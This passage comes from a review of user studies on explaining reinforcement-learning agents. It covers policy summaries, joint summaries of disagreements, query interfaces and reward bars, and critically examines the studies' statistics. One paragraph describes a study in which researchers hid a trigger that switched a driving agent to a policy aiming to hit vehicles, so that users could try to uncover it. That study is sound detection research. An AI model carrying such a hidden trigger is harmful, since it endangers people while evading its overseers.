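Here $T$ is a set of $k$ states with the agent's action in each, $M$ is a model of how the viewer reasons, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy such a viewer would infer from $T$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the inferred policy is to the real policy $\pi$.

$M$ is hard to specify because people might reason in at least two ways. A viewer who reasons by imitation expects the agent to do what it did in similar situations, so after seeing the car overtake a lorry, they predict that it will overtake a bus. A viewer who infers goals first decides what the agent wants, perhaps to arrive quickly, and then works out how it would achieve that. This viewer might predict that the car will leave a congested motorway, even if no clip showed anything similar. The first viewer needs examples that represent many other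 states, while the second needs examples that rule out other possible goals.

Lage and colleagues built summaries for both kinds of viewer and tested them on two tasks. In one, an agent chose among four treatments for simulated HIV patients on the basis of six measurements, with the medical names disguised. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. They gave the summaries to computer models of the two kinds of viewer and also to 147 people, each of whom saw one summary. Everyone had to predict the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

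| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated goal-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

A wrong assumption made the simulated viewers' predictions much less accurate. With the grid summary built for goal inference, one model predicted every action correctly, while the other predicted only about 11%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

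The drop in accuracy was smaller for people and depended on the task. In the HIV task, participants given the summary built for goal inference scored 12 percentage points lower. Asked how they had made their predictions in this task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for patients with similar measurements, and only one person described inferring a goal. On the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference to scores. There, 27% described inferring goals, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify.

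On the grid, participants who inferred goals got 66% right and those who imitated got 27%, although these groups had only 20 and 11 members. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said it responded only to colours, and neither model of the viewer allows for this mistake.

The researchers deliberately picked summaries and test states for which a mismatch greatly lowered the simulated viewers' scores, so a typical mismatch may lower people's scores by less than 12 points. Even the best of the four groups was wrong more than half the time.

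Lage and colleagues ran separate simulations for *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* to look for summaries that suit both kinds of viewer. They found some that did so reasonably well for the HIV task and a small version of Pac-Man, but none for the grid. Amir and colleagues suggest generating several summaries and keeping the one that works best across different viewers, or finding out how a particular person generalises and adapting the summary to them.

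Machine teaching based on imitation partly avoids the problem of unrecognised dangers, since it doesn't use the agent's estimate of how important a state is. But it selects examples that are typical of many states. A dangerous situation that resembles no other would add little to the viewer's overall accuracy, so this method could also leave it out.

### Asking for particular clips

A viewer who is worried about pedestrians could ask to see them. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets people do this. It records the agent in advance and labels every state with simple facts, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between.

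For example, a user can ask for clips where the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, is no longer behind one at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The system translates this into a logical formula:

$$(\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge F\,\neg\text{behind} \wedge F\,G\,\text{lane 4}.$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", $F$ means "at some point from here on" and $G$ means "from here to the end". A search program reads through the recording until it reaches a point where a matching clip could end, and then reads backwards to find where that clip starts. After watching the results, the user can change the question, for example to ask for clips where the car stays behind another vehicle all the way from lane 1 to lane 4.

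The researchers settled on the form as a compromise after early trials in which people could write whatever they liked. Some made requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which no search program could interpret. The final version still allows 30,000 different queries for highway driving and almost 11 billion for Frogger.

Amitai and colleagues report that people without technical training could understand and write queries. In a second study, participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent's behaviour, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. These participants also formed their own theories about the agent and tested them. The researchers noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. With ASQ-IT, a user could investigate this by asking for clips where the frog moves down even though the way ahead is clear.

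ASQ-IT needs no Q-values, so it can show dangers that the agent does not recognise. But users can ask only about facts that an expert has built into the menus, and the system can find only events that happened in the recordings. If a search for pedestrians returns nothing, the user cannot tell how the car would behave around one. Someone also has to think of the question, which is easy for pedestrians but much harder for a tyre exploding on a nearby car.

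## Do summaries help people judge and compare agents?

People watch policy summaries to make decisions, such as which agent to use or when to take over from it. Most experiments so far have tested the choice of agent.

### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time, so that they would know which was better:

| Training episodes | Average score |
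|---|---|
| 200 | 2,262 |
| 400 | 2,732 |
| 2,000 | 3,826 |

Participants learned the rules of the game and passed a quiz. They then watched summaries of two agents and chose which one they wanted to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The videos did not show the score. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents using each of three kinds of summary, making nine choices in total.

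The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler kinds of summary, one made of the first clips of the agent's play and one made of random clips. The first clips show what a person would see if they watched from the start until they ran out of time.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. An odds ratio divides the odds with one kind of summary by the odds with another. It was 12.09 for HIGHLIGHTS against the opening clips and 2.38 for HIGHLIGHTS against random clips. If people were right half the time with the other summary, they would be right about 92% and 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, respectively. By the convention that Amir and Amir follow, the advantage is large over the opening clips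 and small over random clips.

HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than the opening clips for every pair of agents. It beat random clips only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents were too similar to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and the best were so different that random clips were enough.

The second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version meant to avoid near-duplicates. On the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 episodes of training, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The two did not differ significantly on the other pairs. Both did better than random clips, with odds ratios of 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS.

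Participants' comments suggest why variety helped. People often mentioned seeing a ghost catch the weaker agent and the stronger agent eat ghosts in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. But this also shows how much can depend on a single clip. Everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of each agent, whereas the random clips could differ between participants. The 4.2 may therefore reflect those two videos as much as the algorithm. Testing more agents, with several summaries of each, would settle this in a way that testing more people would not.

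### The best agent looked reckless

The opening clips misled participants most when they compared the weakest agent with the best one, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the best agent as taking risks, and one predicted that its risky turns would end its game first. Amir and Amir suspect that it did take more risks at the start. The opening clips did not show that it was also good at escaping from ghosts and reaching the power pills that let it eat them, so viewers may have seen the danger without the skill that made it worthwhile. This is a good argument for summaries, because without one most people would watch from the beginning.

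After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips but not confidence. For the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made participants more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate. Confidence and accuracy rose together only for the hardest pair.

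Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a summary has left out, so a short video may seem enough. If so, a buyer who feels sure about a self-driving car after five clips should not treat that feeling as a sign that the clips were well chosen.

### What a correct choice shows

To choose the better agent, a viewer has to notice something that correlates with a high score. Some participants noticed abilities, such as eating ghosts. Others noticed that one agent had cleared more of the maze, which is close to reading the score off the screen and requires hardly any understanding of the policy. A participant who guessed would also be right half the time.

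A person could choose the better agent and still be unable to predict what it would do in a new position, or to say why it scores higher. In *BXRL*, a paper on explaining recurring patterns of behaviour, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) describe HIGHLIGHTS as a way to find out which moments reveal most about a policy's capabilities and limitations, and what the agent does in them. The experiments fit this description, since they show that people can judge capability better from well-chosen clips, which is useful when picking an agent.

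The task also had a correct answer only because all three agents were playing for the same score. If one self-driving car is faster and another is more cautious, passengers will disagree about which is better, so they need to see how the cars differ before choosing.

### Why two separate summaries can look alike

Amitai and Amir point out that summaries made separately are badly suited to comparing agents. Two competent agents will often have the same important states and act the same way in them. For example, if the summaries of two driving agents show only near-misses, and both agents brake, the videos will look alike even if one agent follows other vehicles much more closely in ordinary traffic.

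Summaries that look different can also be unhelpful. If one shows a car at a motorway exit and the other shows a car at roadworks, the viewer can't tell how either car would have handled the other's situation.

Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, makes a joint summary of both agents, based on states where they would choose different actions. It works as follows:

1. Run one agent, the Leader, in a simulator. In each state, ask the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
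2. When the two choose different actions, save the state and let the Disagreer take over for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten on a simulated highway). Record where it goes.
3. Return to the saved state and let the Leader continue until the next disagreement.
4. After ten simulations, pair each of the Disagreer's detours with what the Leader did from the same state.
5. Score the pairs and keep the five highest, leaving out clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state.
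6. Repeat the whole process with the roles swapped, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

The viewer sees both continuations at once, with a differently coloured rectangle around each agent. For the car behind the lorry, the clip would show the car approaching, then one agent's car overtaking while the other's follows.

### Which disagreements matter

Two agents may disagree thousands of times, so the scoring is important. Amitai and Amir first put both agents' Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1:

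$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}},$$

where $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the agent's lowest and highest Q-values over all states and actions. An agent's value for a state is its highest $Q'$ there, and $V(s)$ is the sum of the two agents' values. If $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer have reached at the end of the detour, the importance of the disagreement is

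$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|.$$

Suppose the two agents value the overtaking car's final position at 0.9 and 0.8, and the following car's at 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are 1.7 and 1.1, so the disagreement scores 0.6. If the cars had passed the lorry on different sides and ended up in the same place, the score would be 0. The algorithm compares where the agents end up because, at the moment of disagreement, each agent may assign the other's action a much lower Q-value even if the choice makes no difference a few seconds later.

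The formula may leave out disagreements that come purely from the agents' different priorities. If one agent values the two final states at 0.9 and 0.5, and the other values them at 0.5 and 0.9, both totals are 1.4 and the score is 0. Amitai and Amir note that the score is high when both agents value one final state highly and the other poorly. It should therefore be more useful for finding the better agent than for showing each agent's priorities.

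Disagreements also can't reveal a weakness that the agents share. If neither car has learned to stop for pedestrians, both will drive on, and the algorithm will record no disagreement.

### Frogger players and highway drivers

Amitai and Amir ran one study of each kind. In the first, 74 participants compared three agents that played Frogger. The Expert scored 110,000 points on average. An agent that was worse at detecting approaching cars scored 55,000, and one with half the training scored 50,000. For each pair of agents, one group saw two separate HIGHLIGHTS videos, which show moments chosen by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The other group saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos, with each agent as Leader in one. Participants then chose the better agent and earned a bonus for correct answers.

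The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was below 0.0001 for both comparisons with the Expert and 0.018 for the comparison between the other two agents. The last result deserves some caution because Amitai and Amir averaged each agent's score over only ten games, and a gap between 55,000 and 50,000 could easily be luck.

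People who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos often thought that the Expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which the frog leaps between logs, apparently without a plan. As with the reckless-looking Pac-Man agent, a few seconds of video made the best player seem worse than it was. The study shows that separate summaries can mislead people badly, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the same clip affected two of the three comparisons.

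Confidence again did not track accuracy. One group was right much more often than the other, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how sure they were.

In the second study, 45 participants watched both kinds of summary for highway-driving agents with different rewards. ClearLane earned reward for speed and for keeping its distance from the car in front, SocialDistance for staying far from the nearest vehicles, and FastRight for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane. Participants judged which agent in a pair showed more of a certain trait.

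The results were less impressive:

- For FastRight and SocialDistance, people did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS ($p = 0.014$). This was mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of SocialDistance happened to show it in FastRight's favourite lane.
- For ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though not significantly ($p = 0.187$). In some clips ClearLane had an empty lane and drove faster than FastRight, so it seemed less concerned about distance.

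Most participants found the two kinds of summary equally helpful. The scoring formula may partly explain the weaker results, since these agents had different priorities and none was simply the best. The answers Amitai and Amir counted as correct are also questionable, because they came from the reward functions, and Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man agents show that an agent's actual priorities can differ from what its reward suggests.

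### Before and after an update

DISAGREEMENTS chooses different moments from HIGHLIGHTS and also shows both agents on the same screen. Either difference could explain the Frogger result. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) come closer to separating the two effects in *Assessing Policy Updates*.

Their participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and tried to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system offered an updated policy, chosen from six ready-made ones, and participants decided whether to accept it. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side, one group on the same board as before, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group received only a notice that the agent had changed.

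People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether an update had helped. The benefit was greatest when the update had made the agent worse, because people tended to assume that their feedback had improved it. Three of the groups had side-by-side videos, so the choice of situation must matter apart from the video format.

This method is harder to use outside an experiment. Finding the right board requires information about how the user would score each policy, and with that information the system could simply report which policy is better. A single board can also show a clear contrast in favour of the policy that does worse overall.

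### Have later studies found the same?

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2018 experiments using the same procedure with new agents. The closest support comes from studies that used HIGHLIGHTS for other purposes. In an extra experiment before their main Frogger study, Amitai and Amir found that HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people compare agents with very different skill levels.

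In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with written summaries. They recorded 50 episodes of an agent trying to unlock a door, turned the observations and actions into text, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe the agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent. But participants given text and those given video did about equally well at matching a summary to one of three short videos of agents, and both groups did better than guessing. For one agent, which had a short field of vision, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

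Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at odd moments. The language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the text was an interpretation of the behaviour. People may have preferred the text partly because that interpretation was fluent.

People's opinions of summaries also did not closely match their performance in a study of teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about a team's coordination better with a new kind of summary than with a simpler one. They rated the new summary as slightly more complete, but their other ratings of the two summaries did not differ significantly.

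### What should a study measure?

These gaps between opinion and performance support the main argument of Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They define an explanation's actionability as its ability to affect or change what people do, and they want researchers to measure it by what people can do with the explanation. For debugging an agent, they suggest several tasks:

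| Task for the participant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | May be easy to guess, and means little over long periods |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Needs a separately trained agent for each goal |
| Predict its next sub-goal | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Say what change to the situation would change its action | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |

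Choosing the better agent is also an objective task, though it isn't on this list. The tasks test different things, so a summary that does well on one may do badly on another. Gyevnar and Towers still want studies to collect ratings, partly so researchers can check whether people's beliefs match their performance. That check is useful because an explanation that makes people sure of a wrong answer may be worse than no explanation.

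Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried the second task with 100 people. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the goal:

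| Explanation | Correct | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence had almost the same rating as the video, but people who relied on it did little better than chance. Their very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time. With the video, very confident answers were right 60.3% of the time, so confidence was at least somewhat informative.

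This result is encouraging for policy summaries because the most successful explanation was a video of behaviour. However, the researchers chose the clip for its similarity to the current situation, not for its importance, and people who saw it were still wrong almost half the time.

The results also show why Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation. Participants who were told only the next action picked "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. They were right fairly often (46.5%) when survival was the true goal, probably because they expected agents to try to survive. A study that tested only that goal would have made the next-action sentence look quite informative.

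*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses a harder test to study the query approach, in which users ask for particular clips. The researchers joined two driving policies so that a trigger, such as being in a certain lane beside another car, switched the agent from one to the other. In one version, the second policy tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students had to work out the trigger. This required knowing when the agent's behaviour changed, which isn't necessary for choosing the better of two Pac-Man players.

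### Measures that need no users

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) object that user studies are specific to a particular audience and hard to compare with one another. They propose measures that a program can calculate. The program records what an agent does, then learns short if-then rules that imitate it, such as "if you are carrying nothing and there is a shelf just ahead, go forward".

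Their main measure, the activation rate, shows how well the rules match the agent. For an action $a$ it is

$$\frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules implied } a}{\text{times the agent took } a}.$$

Another measure, semantic distance, compares two agents. If $A_1(s)$ and $A_2(s)$ are the sets of actions that the two agents' rules imply in state $s$, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{|A_1(s) \cap A_2(s)|}{|A_1(s) \cup A_2(s)|},$$

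averaged over many states. If one car's rules imply only overtaking and the other's allow either overtaking or following, the distance in that state is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Such measures can reveal differences that don't show up in scores. In a game where two agents defend a landmark against a third, the defenders' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the attacker's, although both defenders had the same goal. Veronese and colleagues think each defender had learned to cover a different landmark. The distances also kept changing after the agents' returns had levelled off, so the policies were still developing.

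But these comparisons are between sets of rules, and the rules may describe the agents poorly. In a warehouse task where two robots fetched shelves, the activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to just under 30% at the end, so the final rules failed to account for more than 70% of what the robots did. The activation rate can also overstate how well the rules fit, because it does not penalise rules for implying actions the agent did not take. Rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%, although the program that learns the rules is designed to avoid this.

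The method also still depends partly on human judgment, because someone has to choose the facts that the rules may mention. Part of the objection to user studies applies mainly to ratings, since researchers can check objectively whether a participant picked the higher-scoring agent. The results might still differ between engineers and people recruited online.

User-free measures are most useful for checking whether an explanation is faithful, which participants usually can't judge. These measures can't establish whether anyone understands the explanation, and Veronese and colleagues leave combining theirs with user evaluations to future work. To compare explanations of different kinds, Rachum and colleagues recommend user studies with objective measures of success. Simulated viewers are a possible compromise, but the grid experiment by Lage and colleagues showed that they can differ greatly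 from real viewers.

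## What is gained by showing reward bars and summaries together?

Policy summaries and reward bars each seem to supply what the other lacks, so researchers have tried showing people both. But people with limited time to study both a video and a chart may learn less from each.

### Reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an early experiment that tested reward bars without policy summaries. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who were not studying computer science and had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at every decision. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its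 health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measured how much each component value moved. Brighter colours marked the objects that affected the values most.

Participants worked through 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, together with their group's explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, explains how the researchers marked these descriptions. They awarded 25% for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for misconceptions.

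People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the groups were combined, people who saw bars, with or without maps, did better than people who did not ($p = 0.012$). The same comparison for saliency maps gave $p = 0.086$. Bars therefore probably helped, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish how much they help by themselves.

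Part of the benefit may also have come from the introduction to the bars rather than the bars themselves. The researchers told participants that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, and participants could earn a quarter of the marks by writing that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen bars, and those 36 could have learned it from the introduction without reading the charts.

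The best evidence for reward bars is that some people used them to find a fault in the agent, a misplaced aversion to friendly damage left over from its training. All eight participants who pointed this out had seen the bars, and someone who only watched the agent would probably not have noticed it. But about 60 people saw the bars, so most of them did not mention the problem.

Saliency maps seemed to help people notice other things about the agent. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that it behaved differently when close to dying had seen the maps.

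### Predicting the next attack

No group was consistently best at predicting the agent's next attack, and nobody improved over the 14 decisions. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, so the reward bars could help only if people had learned something from earlier decisions that applied to the new one.

This may have happened with enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy on the map, while many participants expected it to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city. In all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups that saw reward bars predicted the agent's choice better than both groups that didn't. The agent's six reward components covered forts, towns and cities, and people who studied the bars may have noticed that none covered tanks.

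This result could be due to chance. If four groups were ranked at random, two particular groups would take the top two places about one time in six, or in two or three of 14 decisions. But this would be less likely to happen by chance in exactly the decisions that involved a tank.

Reward bars could also leave out information people needed. In one decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar forts, and everyone who had seen only bars predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this choice depended mainly on the agent's own health. A saliency map can show that health matters, but reward bars can't, because health is part of the state, not a type of reward.

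People who saw bars rated their task as significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps ($p = 0.007$). The group that saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The extra time this group needed was more than the sum of the extra time for bars alone and for maps alone. On three of the 14 decisions, this group predicted worst and the group with no explanation predicted best.

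### Adding saliency maps to a summary

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran what they believe is the first user study to combine local and global explanations of a reinforcement-learning agent. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One learned from the normal game score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

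The 133 participants watched videos of five moments from each agent's play. For half of them, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen the moments, and for the other half the researchers had drawn them at random. Within each half, some participants also saw a saliency map in green over the video. They picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and later chose the better player in each pair of agents:

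| Summary | Score for picking objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of moments mattered much more than the maps. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries led to significantly better results on both tasks than summaries of random moments. Adding maps to either kind of summary did not significantly improve results on either task. The improvement came closest to significance when participants chose between agents using random moments ($p = 0.062$).

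The maps may have made people worse at picking objects. Among people shown random moments, those who also saw maps scored half as high on this task as those who didn't. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the score and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for the opposite effect would have given roughly 0.035. Nobody had predicted this effect, so it may be a fluke, but it is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless.

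The maps seemed more useful when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, these descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without ($p = 0.088$). People with maps more often realised that the agents mostly attended to the area around Pac-Man.

Huber and colleagues think that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video and that most people did not know how to interpret them. In early trials, some people took it as a good sign when an agent's attention covered many parts of the screen, although that agent had not yet learned what was important. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their choice of objects mentioned the green highlighting.

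### Bars at important and at random moments

Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps used in the earlier study with reward bars. They expected bars to be easier to interpret because they directly show what an agent expects from each kind of reward. Wherever they showed bars, they also used still images instead of videos so that people had time to read the bars.

They ran one experiment with highway drivers and another with Ms. Pac-Man players. In each, they divided participants at random among four groups:

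| Choice of moments | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Short videos | Still images with bars |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Short videos | Still images with bars |

Each participant saw eight moments per agent on the highway, or five in Pac-Man. The videos included the 10 steps before and after each chosen state. The reward bars covered all five available actions on the highway, but only the agent's chosen action in Pac-Man, because several of the nine actions there do the same thing.

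The four drivers differed in what earned them reward:

| Highway agent | Right-most lane | Changing lanes | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast and Furious | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Dazed and Confused | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Basic | 15 | 0 | 0 |

For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues started with the same rewards for all three agents and multiplied them by different weights. After the multiplication, the agents earned these amounts:

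| Pac-Man agent | Normal pill | Power pill | Blue ghost | Dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 to 160 | −10 |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 to 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 to 1,600 | −0.1 |

Blue ghosts are the ones that Pac-Man can eat.

Participants had to work out what each agent preferred, such as whether a driver cared more about speeding up or about the right-most lane. The survey questions that Septon and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the paper offered three answers, one for each item and one for "cares about both the same", so someone who guessed would be right about a third of the time. Before starting, even the groups without bars learned that the agent predicts its future score from several components and chooses the action with the highest predicted score.

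Septon and colleagues recruited 164 people for each experiment and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. This left 127 people in the highway experiment, which lost almost a quarter of its participants, and 159 in the Pac-Man experiment, which lost 3%. If some groups in the highway experiment lost more people than others, the comparison between them could be biased.

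Reward bars helped in both games. On the highway, both groups with bars identified preferences significantly better than both groups without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. In Pac-Man, the p-values for the same four comparisons were all below 0.001.

HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no reward bars. Without them, its videos led to significantly better answers than videos of random moments ($p = 0.002$). One participant wrote that the Power Pill agent would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around, which is useful evidence about the agent's priorities. On the highway, answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of video.

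HIGHLIGHTS videos with reward bars did better than HIGHLIGHTS videos alone in both games, but not significantly better in either game than reward bars shown at random moments. So people who already had the bars gained little or nothing from a careful choice of moments.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the reward bars conveyed the agents' preferences so well that it hardly mattered which moments the summary showed. They add that highway drivers can do only a few things, so any selection of moments may look much the same. This seems plausible, since a simulated car with five actions has fewer ways to reveal its priorities than an agent in a maze of pills and ghosts.

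### When two preferences are close

Septon and colleagues did find cases where the combination seemed to help. Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a smaller gap than most. For this agent, the groups had the following success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for the true rate:

| Explanation | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
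|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
| Random moments with bars | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| HIGHLIGHTS video | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Random video | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 |

The reward bars fairly clearly helped here. People who watched videos alone did no better than chance, and adding bars roughly doubled the success rate.

The benefit of choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS is much less certain. The observed difference was 0.11 (0.55 versus 0.44), but based on the intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.28. Fast and Furious was also one of four drivers, and a difference this large could easily appear for one of them by chance.

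The interval around 0.44 is also surprisingly narrow. An interval that small would require about 95 people if it came from a single question with a right and a wrong answer, but the whole experiment kept 127 people across four groups. The rate may be an average over several questions about this agent, or the interval may be wrong. If the correct interval is wider, the case for combining reward bars and summaries is even weaker.

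The second example, from Pac-Man, is less persuasive. The Blue Ghost agent's Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills were close, and participants had to recognise that it preferred the ghosts. The success rates were 0.31 for HIGHLIGHTS with bars, 0.30 for HIGHLIGHTS videos, 0.20 for random moments with bars and 0.12 for random videos. All four are below the one-third expected from guessing. Bars added almost nothing to HIGHLIGHTS, so the example is better evidence for choosing moments well than for combining bars with summaries. Septon and colleagues print the same interval, 0.17 to 0.46, for both 0.31 and 0.20, which is probably a misprint for 0.20.

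Participants who saw bars of nearly equal height may also have had a good reason for a "wrong" answer. If the expected reward from pills is about the same as from ghosts, they could reasonably conclude that both are equally important to the agent.

### Reading the answer off the chart

The experiment's main weakness is that participants had to report almost exactly what the bars display. If the Normal Pill agent's bars had heights of 40 for normal pills, 8 for power pills and 5 for blue ghosts, a participant could answer every question about this agent correctly by ranking the bars by height, without knowing which way Pac-Man would turn at the next junction. One participant explained an answer this way, saying that the graph clearly showed the preference.

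In Pac-Man, the researchers relied partly on the agents' Q-values to decide which answers were correct. The bars, unlike the videos, therefore showed people some of the evidence used to choose those answers. The very low p-values in Pac-Man may partly reflect this advantage.

On the highway, the answer key came from the reward settings, so people who read the bars correctly could have been marked wrong. If Fast and Furious had more opportunities to change lanes than to speed up, its bar for changing lanes might be taller in some scenes despite the smaller reward, but the official answer would still be speed.

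Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition particularly well. The experiment is good evidence that people without technical training can read reward bars and use them to rank an agent's priorities, but weak evidence that bars give a better understanding of an agent in general. Testing that would require a task whose answer neither the bars nor the clips show, such as predicting the agent's action in a new situation or finding a hidden fault.

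The tallest bar also may not be the one that decided the agent's choice, because a component can have a high value for every action. The highway charts let people compare actions, but the Pac-Man charts showed only the chosen move, so participants could see what the agent expected after that move but not why it preferred it to another. The highway charts had components for the three things that earned reward but none for crashing, so people could not learn from them how much danger a driver accepted.

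### Still images against videos

Whenever Septon and colleagues added reward bars, they also replaced the video with a still image, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of removing the video. Including a group that saw still images without bars would have solved this problem.

The change probably made the task harder for the people with bars, because they could not see what happened before or after the moment shown. If so, the experiment underestimates how useful the bars were. But a still image may have helped some people by giving them less to watch.

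A HIGHLIGHTS summary normally shows short clips, but the group that saw HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars saw only one frame from each clip. The experiment therefore tested whether the bars are more useful at important moments than at random ones, not whether people learn more from seeing the bars and clips together.

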